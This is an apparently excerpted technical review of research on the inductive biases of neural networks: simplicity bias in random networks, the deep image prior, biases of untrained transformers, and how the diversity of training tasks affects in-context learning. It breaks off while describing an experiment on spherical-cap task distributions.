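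The reason is that a probable function always has a short description. A program that contains the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, calculate P(f) for every function and give each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. By a standard result in information theory, a function of probability p can have a codeword of about log₂(1/p) digits, which is seven digits for the perceptron's constant function. The program and the codeword together specify f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

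This argument is weak for functions of seven inputs. Their strings are only 128 digits long, and a program that describes a neural network is probably longer than that. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why the rule works so well for small systems with this measure.

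The rule is also only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be very improbable. Nor does it show that a network has any bias, because the uniform draw satisfies it too. That draw gives each function a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, which is below the limit for practically every function. As Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, the argument shows only that any functions a network strongly favours must be simple.

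Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias directly by drawing the weights of a network up to ten billion times and counting how often each function appeared. The network had seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. All of the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), or about 1 per cent for the most common function and 0.01 per cent for the hundredth. This relationship was nearly the same for different distributions of the weights. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this assumes that the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, and ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten orders of magnitude.

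### Insensitivity to changes in the input

Other evidence does not rely on compression programs. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) asked how much of an input must change before a random network changes its output. They studied very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n binary digits into two classes.

The first theorem is that, for large n, the nearest string in the other class differs from the original in at least √(n/(2π ln n)) digits on average, which is about 4.8 digits for n = 1,000. The second is that, when digits are flipped one after another in random order, the average number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3, or some 330 flips for a string of 1,000 digits. For a function drawn uniformly at random, by contrast, one well-chosen flip is almost always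 enough to change the class, and flipping digits at random takes two flips on average.

The sign of the network's output determines the class. Across random networks, this output has variance Q. In a wide ReLU network, flipping one digit changes the output by a random amount with variance at most 4Q/n. If the changes from successive flips are roughly independent, h flips change the output by an amount with variance at most 4Qh/n. This combined change becomes as large as the output only when h reaches about n/4. De Palma and colleagues offer this rough argument for intuition, and their proofs are more careful.

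A function can have a short description and still be sensitive to small changes in its input. The parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, can be computed by a very short program, but flipping any one bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability in a random network shrinks exponentially with n. A random network's sensitivity also depends on the type of unit. With tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1, the distance to the nearest string in the other class still grows in the same way with n. However, the constant multiplying that growth can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network of realistic size might be quite sensitive.

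### Measuring the functions of random networks

The Boolean results did not show whether other architectures share the bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested a wide range of architectures on continuous inputs. Most of their networks took two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one number. They drew the weights from a uniform distribution whose range was set by a common initialisation rule and multiplied by an adjustable factor. They then evaluated each network on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which gave a greyscale picture of its function. Smooth functions produced soft gradients, and complicated ones looked more like static.

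They scored each picture in three ways. The first breaks it down into waves of different frequencies and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k and ‖k‖ is the size of that frequency, ignoring direction. For example, a wave of frequency 1 and strength 3 combined with a wave of frequency 9 and strength 1 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3. A single wave of frequency 3 gets the same score, so the average can hide differences. Teney and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the strengths in random networks always clustered around a single peak.

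The second score does the same with polynomials, using their order instead of frequency. The third measures how well Lempel-Ziv compression shortens the sequence produced by rounding the outputs to ten levels and reading the picture column by column. The three scores agreed closely.

Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. Such networks can still represent complicated functions, but only with precise combinations of weights that random draws almost never produce. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units computed much more complicated functions as their depth or weights increased.

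The shape of the units helps explain this. Doubling the weights and threshold terms of a ReLU layer doubles its outputs, so the function keeps its shape. In a tanh layer, the same change makes each unit's switch from low to high twice as steep.

Teney and colleagues then added other common components to the networks, with these results:

| Component | Effect on complexity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
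| ReLU and similar units | Lowers it | Plain ReLU keeps it low at any depth or weight size |
| Residual connections | Lower it | They add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the nonlinear step |
| Layer normalisation | Lowers it | It rescales the values inside a layer, which cancels the effect of weight size |
| Small weights | Lower it | They matter mainly for units other than ReLU |
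| Width | No effect | Extra units let a network represent more functions but leave typical ones as simple as before |
| Size of threshold terms | No effect | |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian units | Raise it | The increase depends on depth and weight size |
| Large weights | Raise it | They have almost no effect on plain ReLU networks |
| Depth | Raises it | It has almost no effect on plain ReLU networks |
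| Multiplying internal values together | Raises it | This holds even with ReLU units; attention also multiplies values |

The row on depth is compatible with the proof that extra ReLU layers make outputs more lopsided. That proof concerns how many inputs a network maps to 1 after its output is thresholded at zero, while the scores here describe the shape of the output before thresholding. Either can change without the other. For example, adding a large constant to a function's output makes every result a 1 without altering the function's shape.

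Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. It adds up sine waves, one for each frequency the grid can show, and its adjustable values set the strength and position of each wave. With random values, all frequencies are equally strong on average, and the picture looks like white noise.

They trained this network on 40 per cent of the pixels in a photograph and had it predict the rest. It reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions looked essentially random. The network had enough capacity to represent the whole photograph, but many combinations of waves fit the known pixels, and it had no bias towards those in which neighbouring pixels were alike. This is close to the coin-toss case, in which the known values give no information about the others.

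### Whether all neural networks have this bias

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that neural networks in general are biased towards simplicity. In their view, real-world data from very different fields also tend to have low complexity, and this match would explain why one architecture can work in so many fields.

As a test, they took networks designed for images and trained them on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each column of a table became a pixel, although the resulting pictures had no meaningful layout. They then used a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. If a program of K bits can describe the trained model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate rises by no more than about

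√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits can lose at most about 19 percentage points. For a model of 100,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is almost useless. Goldblum and colleagues managed to compress their image networks enough for the theorem to account for most of their performance on the tables.

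This is good evidence that networks designed for images can also find simple patterns elsewhere, but weaker evidence about where the preference comes from. The networks had been trained, and training may itself favour simple solutions. Goldblum and colleagues also report a preference for simple sequences in language models with random weights, where training cannot be the cause. But those models contain residual connections and layer normalisation, two of the components shown in the table to lower complexity.

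Teney and colleagues object that such tests mostly examine popular architectures, which researchers have developed over decades by keeping the components that worked on their data and dropping the rest. If simple functions suit most of that data, these architectures will share a bias towards them even if neural networks in general do not.

Their experiments and earlier work support this objection. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the seven-input experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with a smooth, S-shaped unit called erf in place of ReLU. As they increased the variance of the weights, the bias towards simple functions disappeared. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks whose units have a hat-shaped response showed no tendency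 to learn low frequencies first during training.

These counterexamples show that the bias is not universal. The remaining disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Yang and Salman also proved that a weak form of the bias holds for every network of the kind they studied. A network can therefore favour simple functions slightly more than chance would and still produce complicated ones almost every time. Goldblum and colleagues' claim seems right for most networks in common use, but much of the bias comes from the networks' components.

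A strong bias towards simplicity is not always an advantage. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find the activation functions that gave the best results on new data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth version of it, with little improvement in accuracy. When the task was to predict a digit's value as a number instead of a class, the search found irregular activation functions that did clearly better. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and networks with learned activation functions closed the gap. In these cases, the improved networks computed more complicated functions than the ReLU networks.

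### Networks with an adjustable bias

Comparing different architectures cannot fully isolate the effect of the bias toward simple functions, because the architectures also differ in other ways. A better test would vary the bias within a single architecture. Tanh networks allow this, but ReLU networks are unsuitable because their bias hardly changes with the size of the weights. In a tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs.

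Mingard, Rees and colleagues first described such a test in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), later published as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used a tanh network with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and varied σ, which sets the spread of the initial weights. The network's prior was much like a ReLU network's at σ = 1, but its preference for simple functions was weaker at σ = 8.

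They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 patterns until neither made any training errors, and tested them on the other 64. There were 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and a learner that chose among those functions at random did no better than chance on any target. When the target function was simple, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ = 8. Both networks did badly on very complicated targets.

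The poor results at σ = 8 are surprising at first, because that network still had a strong bias. By the estimate of Mingard and colleagues, its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

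2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α = 1, the two effects cancel and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is roughly what happened at σ = 1. But if α is 0.8, a random network is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to have a complexity of 120 as a complexity of 20. Even an enormous bias towards individual simple functions can therefore be too weak to make a typical function simple.

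In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen limit on complexity. Errors were lowest when the limit matched the target's complexity. As they raised it further, the random learner's errors grew steadily, while those of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed. This fits their explanation, since allowing complicated functions should have little effect on a network that rarely produces them.

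Changing σ may also affect how training proceeds, so the difference in errors might not come from the prior alone. To check this, Mingard and colleagues used the random networks to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all patterns fits m randomly chosen examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior probability by this factor, using the functions with the lowest errors. The results matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found, for both values of σ and several targets. The prior is therefore the most likely explanation, at least for networks of this size. Larger tanh networks also did worse on two standard sets of images as σ increased, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the full prediction for those cases.

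The experiment is a counterexample to Betker's claim that training settings affect only efficiency. The two tanh networks had the same layers and fitted the same training examples perfectly, but their outputs on the remaining patterns differed.

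## What untrained image networks and transformers do

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Unlike the sine-wave network of Teney and colleagues, they usually favour images in which neighbouring pixels are alike. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used them to restore damaged photographs without training them on any other photographs.

### Restoring a photograph without training data

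To remove the noise from a photograph x₀, Ulyanov and colleagues took these steps:

1. They gave random weights to a convolutional network with about two million weights.
2. They filled its input z with random noise, which normally stayed fixed from then on.
3. They adjusted the weights θ little by little so that the output image f_θ(z) came closer to the noisy photograph. The error to reduce was ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖², the sum of the squared differences.
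4. They stopped after a limited number of steps and kept the output at that point as the restored photograph.

When the network is fitted to a noisy photograph, it reproduces the photograph much sooner than the noise, so stopping early can remove noise. If the fitting goes on long enough, the network reproduces the noise too. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two. The shuffled version has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference must come from how they are arranged.

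For other kinds of damage, only step 3 changes. If half the pixels are missing, the error covers only the known pixels, and the network's output fills in the rest. To enlarge a small photograph, the network produces a large image, and the error compares a shrunken copy of that image with the original photograph.

The usual score for restored images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(255/e) decibels, where e is the typical error on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On nine colour photographs with a typical noise of 25, or about 20.2 decibels, the method scored 29.22 after 1,800 steps, which corresponds to an error of about 9. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised the score to 30.43, and averaging two runs raised it to 31.00. CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method, scored 31.42.

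Enlarging photographs better shows how much the architecture contributes. On a standard test at four times the original size, simple interpolation scored 28.43, the untrained network 29.90, and SRResNet, a network trained on a large set of images, 32.10. The untrained network closed about 40 per cent of the gap between interpolation and SRResNet, and a similar share on a second test. Ulyanov and colleagues thought that it closed most of the visible gap. They did not expect it to fill a large hole in a face, because that requires knowing what faces look like.

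### Why the photograph appears before the noise

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, proved that early stopping removes noise in a simple two-layer network. They split the target image into waves of different frequencies. After τ steps, the network has fitted roughly a fraction

1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)^τ

of wave i, where η is the step size and σᵢ depends on the network's filter. With the usual filters, σᵢ falls quickly as the frequency rises. Suppose that ησᵢ² is 0.1 for a broad wave and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps, the network has fitted 99.5 per cent of the broad wave and only 5 per cent of the fine one. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted more than 99 per cent of both.

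Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Stopping at step 50 therefore keeps most of the photograph and little of the noise. If the clean image uses only the p lowest of n frequencies, the remaining squared error is about p/n times that of the noise, up to a constant factor. Early stopping also loses fine detail, because it acts as a low-pass filter (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019, *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*).

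The result depends on gradual fitting, so the experiment does not measure the prior over functions, P(f). But the architecture determines which frequencies the network fits first. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi replaced fixed filters with trainable ones, the network fitted a test image only slightly faster than it fitted noise, and this difference disappeared as they added weights.

The upsampling steps in most image networks use fixed filters to enlarge a small grid of values by interpolating between them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, tested a network whose other layers handled each pixel separately. It still removed noise with upsampling but did much worse without it, and shrinking the network did not make up for the loss. The architecture's bias therefore comes largely from upsampling. Stronger filters kept the noise out for longer, but the strongest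 one blurred the photographs and gave the worst results. Wide, shallow networks were better for photographs with fine texture, while smoother scenes benefited from more upsampling.

The method's main weakness is still the need to stop training at the right step. In one example from *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues, 2025), the best output came at step 340 of 2,500. The right step also differed among four photographs of cats, although the network started from the same weights each time.

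*A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of two noisy copies of the same photograph. If the network fits only one copy, its expected squared difference from the other equals its true error plus the variance of the noise. That variance is constant, so the expected difference and the true error are smallest at the same training step. Since a second copy is rarely available, the paper uses substitutes such as another colour channel of the same photograph. Across four sets of photographs and three types of noise, two of its stopping rules fell short of the best possible stop by 0.11 to 0.71 decibels on average. An established rule, which tracks fluctuations in the output, fell short by 0.64 to 3.15 decibels.

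Alkhouri and colleagues also report that newer versions match or beat diffusion models trained on large datasets at reconstructing medical scans. But these versions add other techniques, so their performance is not due to the architecture alone. One version repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next input and penalises differences between the two.

### Simple sequences from random transformers

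Alkhouri and colleagues say that nearly all of this work uses convolutional networks, and they list networks with attention as a question for future research. The evidence for transformers comes from text and symbols rather than images.

Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and a single random starting token (a word or word fragment). They then had it generate 100 more tokens, always choosing the one with the highest predicted probability. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of weights and measured how much Lempel-Ziv compression shortened the results.

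The sequences were relatively simple on average, as Goldblum and colleagues had found. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Larger values inside the network also increased the complexity, and extra layers magnified these differences. Teney and colleagues had found broadly the same pattern in simpler networks, so transformers probably get the bias from the same components.

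This experiment is narrower than the one with greyscale pictures, which covered a whole range of inputs. Here, a network that repeats one token forever counts as extremely simple, regardless of what it would do with other inputs. Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias could explain why trained language models tend to repeat themselves, but experiments on untrained networks cannot show whether it does.

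### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through its middle layers. An output layer, the unembedding, converts the result into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, and left the middle layers at their random starting weights. They set four tasks:

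- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- judging whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

The random transformers with two layers and a width of 1,024 (the length of each token's list of numbers) scored a median of 100 per cent on each of the four tasks over ten sets of random weights. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored only 53 per cent on the ten-digit sums even with all its weights trained.

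The random layers could add numbers only when the embeddings put them into a suitable form. In the remainder task, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, which turns addition into something like moving the hand of a clock. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, the network got 47.9 per cent of the training sums right but only 0.4 per cent of new ones, about the same as guessing. When they trained the embeddings too, it got all the new sums right. This is the paper's best evidence for a useful bias, because the network had to generalise and not just fit its examples.

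Width was crucial to the random transformers' success. At a width of 16, they scored only 1.3 per cent on the remainder task, while fully trained transformers of the same width scored 97.2 per cent. A wide random network performs many different small computations, and the embeddings can be chosen to use a few of them. Much of the success may therefore come from the variety of computations available in a wide network rather than from a bias towards arithmetic.

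Zhong and Andreas found that random transformers are clearly limited on tasks that do not fit into a few dimensions. When the task was to memorise arbitrary values for pairs of numbers, a fully trained transformer of width 128 recalled 80.5 per cent of the values and a random one of the same width recalled 4.5 per cent. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical but rambling text. It predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained transformer of width 32, although the random one had about 14 times as many trainable weights.

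### A favourite token before training

Random transformers also have biases that look much less useful. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained GPT-2 and recorded which next token it rated most likely for each. One token came first 58.5 times as often as the most common token in a uniform random draw of the same size. With about 50,000 tokens to draw from, the most common one would appear only two or three times, so GPT-2's top token must have come first in more than 100 sequences.

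Li and colleagues then varied the model, the sequence length and the seed (the number that determines the random weights). The table gives the percentage of sequences in which the most common prediction came first.

| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 3.95 | 6.20 | 6.35 |
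| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 5.20 | 7.45 | 10.20 |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In GPT-2, the preference grows with sequence length and model size. Li and colleagues call the preference consistent across architectures, but the figures for Meta's LLaMA-2 hardly support this. The model's favourite token ranked first in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences, while by chance alone the most common token would rank first in about four. Longer sequences did not strengthen the effect either.

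Li and colleagues trace the preference in GPT-2 to its activation function. The effect is clearest with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If two unrelated inputs give a unit independent values from a standard normal distribution, each value averages 1/√(2π) after ReLU, so their product averages 1/(2π). The square of either value averages 1/2. The ratio of these two averages, 1/π or about 0.32, is the similarity of the layer's outputs for the two inputs, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. A second layer raises the similarity to 0.49, and with more layers it approaches 1. With tanh, positive and negative values cancel, so the similarity stays at zero.

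Attention then strengthens the effect. In an untrained transformer, it takes almost an even average over the tokens so far, which preserves what they have in common and cancels much of the rest. In a simplified model with one ReLU layer followed by an average over T tokens, the similarity between two unrelated sequences is

T/(T + π − 1),

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. This helps explain why longer sequences produce stronger preferences. In a more realistic 12-layer network, the similarity was 0.46 with all components, 0.25 without attention, and practically zero with attention alone. Different sequences thus end up pointing in much the same direction inside the network, and the favourite is usually the token whose embedding best matches that direction.

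The same reasoning suggests why LLaMA-2 differs. Its activation function, SwiGLU, multiplies each activated value by a second random sum that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The results therefore average to zero, whereas ReLU's average is positive, and unrelated inputs stay unrelated.

### Biases of the architecture and quirks of the seed

The GPT-2 models all tend to have a favourite token, but which token it is depends on the seed. In the larger GPT-2, it was token 23062 for seed 42 and token 20694 for seed 43, at every length. In the small GPT-2, seed 42 produced a different favourite at each length, so the seed alone doesn't always determine the token.

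If the embeddings are also random, each token is equally likely to become the favourite, because swapping the labels of two tokens does not change the probabilities. The favourite may happen to suit the training text, but it is no more likely to do so than any other token. Li and colleagues report that traces of the initial preference survive training, but that does not make the preference helpful.

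A bias can systematically improve generalisation only if it recurs from one random draw to the next. Convolutional networks have such a bias. They tend to fit low frequencies first, which helps because photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Ulyanov and colleagues got better results by averaging two runs, which fits this explanation. Both runs recovered much the same photograph, while some of their errors differed and partly cancelled.

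The similarity between unrelated sequences in GPT-2 also recurs across seeds, but it is less clearly useful. It makes the network less sensitive to its input, which helps only if the differences between inputs are irrelevant. A language model usually needs to give different continuations to unrelated texts, so training has to undo much of this bias.

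## The view that varied training tasks produce a general learner

Some researchers expect a network to acquire a useful bias, and become a general learner, by training on enough varied tasks.

Proponents of this view argue that a specialised solution is the easier way to lower the training error when there are few tasks, and that a general one becomes easier as tasks multiply. Suppose that all the training sequences come from four linear functions of ten inputs. A network can store the 40 coefficients, use an example or two to recognise the function, and then predict almost perfectly. With a million functions, it would have to store ten million coefficients, whereas a procedure for fitting any linear function would take up no more room than before. Similar tasks also favour specialisation, because if all the functions are nearly identical, the network can answer with a typical one and almost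 ignore the examples.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this view in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They wanted a general learner with as little built-in bias as possible, and made its training tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a fixed random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer then read labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

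With few tasks, the transformer memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. From about 8,192 (2¹³) tasks, it also learned new tasks from examples, even tasks made from other image datasets. After 99 examples, it classified 62 per cent of the clothing images in Fashion MNIST correctly, compared with 51 per cent for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, it reached only 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

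However, varied training tasks were not enough on their own. An LSTM trained in the same way scored 25 per cent on new digit tasks, while the transformer scored 74 per cent. Kirsch and colleagues found that such learners depend heavily on how much memory they can use when making a prediction, which is a property of the architecture.

### Learning a bias from many tasks

The idea is older than transformers. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011, first published in 2000) formalised it. In Baxter's model, an "environment" is a probability distribution over related tasks. The learner receives n tasks from the environment, with m examples of each, and a family of hypothesis spaces, which are sets of candidate functions. Choosing one of these sets amounts to choosing a bias, because the learner then considers only the functions in it. For instance, a set of functions whose outputs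 don't change when an image is slightly rotated would help with recognising any handwritten character.

Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ every set in the family satisfies

average error on new tasks ≤ average error on the training tasks + ε,

where each average uses the best function in the set for each task. The number of tasks is large enough if

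n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C/δ),

where C measures how many substantially different sets the family contains. (The theorem also requires n to be at least 64/ε², and has a similar condition for m.) The formula is very cautious. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it asks for about 130,000 tasks even if C = 1, when the learner has no real choice to make.

A related result shows why many tasks can help. If the tasks share useful features that a neural network must discover, the number of examples needed per task is proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks. Here a is the number of examples needed by a learner that already knows the features, and b reflects the difficulty of finding them. If a is 50 and b is 10,000, a learner with one task needs 10,050 examples, leaving constants aside, while a learner with 100 tasks needs 150 per task. Baxter also describes an experiment with Japanese characters,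 in which a distance measure learned from 400 characters also worked for 2,600 others.

The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. It limits only the average error, so the error on some tasks may be much higher. If the average error is at most 0.05, for example, up to a quarter of new tasks could still have an error of 0.2 or more. The theorem also does not establish what a transformer will do if its training repeats a finite list of tasks, since the transformer might learn only those tasks and not the environment that produced them.

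### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied training on a finite list of tasks. They drew M linear functions of eight inputs, with coefficients from a standard normal distribution, and kept the same M functions throughout training. Task diversity here means M, the number of tasks. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of one function, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. For testing, they drew new functions from the same distribution.

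They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One is the best possible predictor for the M training tasks, and is therefore specialised. It estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = Σ wᵢ e^(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σ e^(−Sᵢ/2σ²),

where wᵢ stands for the coefficients of training task i, Sᵢ for that task's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² for the variance of the noise. This is the posterior mean for M equally likely tasks, so its answers are always averages of the training tasks. The other predictor is the best one for the whole normal distribution. It is called ridge regression, and it estimates the coefficients as

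ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs and y the outputs. This is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It makes no use of the list of training tasks.

The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the specialised predictor, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding tasks. As expected, the extra training made the model more specialised with roughly 1,000 to 16,384 (2¹⁴) tasks, but with 32,768 (2¹⁵) it brought the model closer to ridge regression.

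The transformer departed from the ideal predictor for the training mixture by behaving like ridge regression. Ridge regression has a higher error on the training tasks than the specialised predictor, so the transformer had not fully minimised the error it was trained to reduce. It had ample data to estimate each task's eight coefficients. With 32,768 tasks, it saw each one about 3,900 times, with 16 examples each time.

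A predictor that remembers the training tasks only approximately might also do reasonably well on new ones. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the specialised predictor with a cloud of nearby tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold rose fairly slowly with the number of inputs, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to fill the space evenly would grow exponentially. The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². A penalty on large weights also lowered it, but made the network somewhat less accurate. Both effects fit the idea that a network learns the general solution when storing the tasks is too difficult.

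### Whether the general solution lasts

A transformer can approach the general solution early in training and later move away from it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on almost the same regression problem. With intermediate numbers of training tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised predictor, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The specialised predictor is more accurate on the training tasks but more complex than ridge regression, and accuracy counts for more as training continues.

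Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula. After N training steps, they put the logarithm of the odds in favour of the specialised solution at

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is the general solution's extra error on the training tasks and ΔK is a penalty for the specialised solution's extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The network's predictions should then be an average of the two solutions' predictions, weighted by these odds. After fitting three constants, including α and γ, they could predict the outputs of transformers throughout training, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression (1 would be a perfect match).

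Adding tasks raises ΔK, because the specialised solution has more to store, and lowers ΔL, because the training tasks cover more of the space of possible tasks. If α is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, the switch to the specialised solution would take 16 times as many steps.

On this account, a large number of tasks mainly delays specialisation. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards the specialised solution even with many tasks, and they dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that longer training above the threshold only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had looked for this drift by training their smaller transformer for two million steps, but did not find it above that model's threshold. The two results are compatible if the drift can be too slow to notice, which is possible under the formula because the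 delay becomes very long as ΔL approaches zero.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing from the data alone, without fitted constants. In their model, a topic is a list of probabilities for K words, and each document consists of T words drawn from one of D topics. The general solution simply counts words. After t words, it gives each word a probability of

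(number of times it has appeared + 1)/(t + K).

The specialised solution stores the D topics and works out which of them a document comes from. The theory predicts that the general solution appears after about K²/(2TG) documents, regardless of the number of topics, where G is its gain over guessing all words equally. The specialised solution appears after about DK/T documents, when the words in the training data begin to outnumber the probabilities that define the topics. With a vocabulary of K = 32 words, D = 512 topics and documents of T = 128 words, that is only about 128 documents.

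One-layer transformers matched both predictions. With many topics, they first learned to count, a method that also worked on new topics, and then specialised as the data grew. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a growing dataset will always end the general phase unless something limits the network or its training.

Raventós and colleagues' transformer had far more data than this rule seems to require. Its 32,768 tasks have 262,144 coefficients in total, and it trained on about two billion examples. If the rule carries over to regression, some limit on the network or its training must have kept the transformer near ridge regression. That would fit the effects of network size and of the penalty on large weights. In that case, the threshold of about 2¹⁵ tasks is specific to this network and its training, and a larger or more thoroughly trained network might need many more tasks.

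Training on more tasks can also make a learner less accurate on the tasks it was trained on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies functions whose output depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs. With the total number of training prompts fixed, adding tasks improved both learners' results on new tasks. The kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks, while the other learner mostly improved. Part of the kernel learner's loss may be due to having fewer prompts per task.

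A model cannot memorise a list of functions if every sequence uses a new one, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments. But the training tasks can still be too similar to one another, however many there are.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much the training tasks differed. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, and its coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so the possible tasks are the points on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of one chosen point, the pole. This region is a spherical cap, and the angle is its half-angle. A half-angle of 15 degrees gives a small patch around the pole, 90 degrees gives half the sphere, and 180 degrees gives all of it.

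They trained 12 transformers, with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Each sequence had 50 examples of a newly drawn task. They then tested every model on tasks at various distances from the pole, up to 175 degrees, which is almost the opposite point of the sphere.

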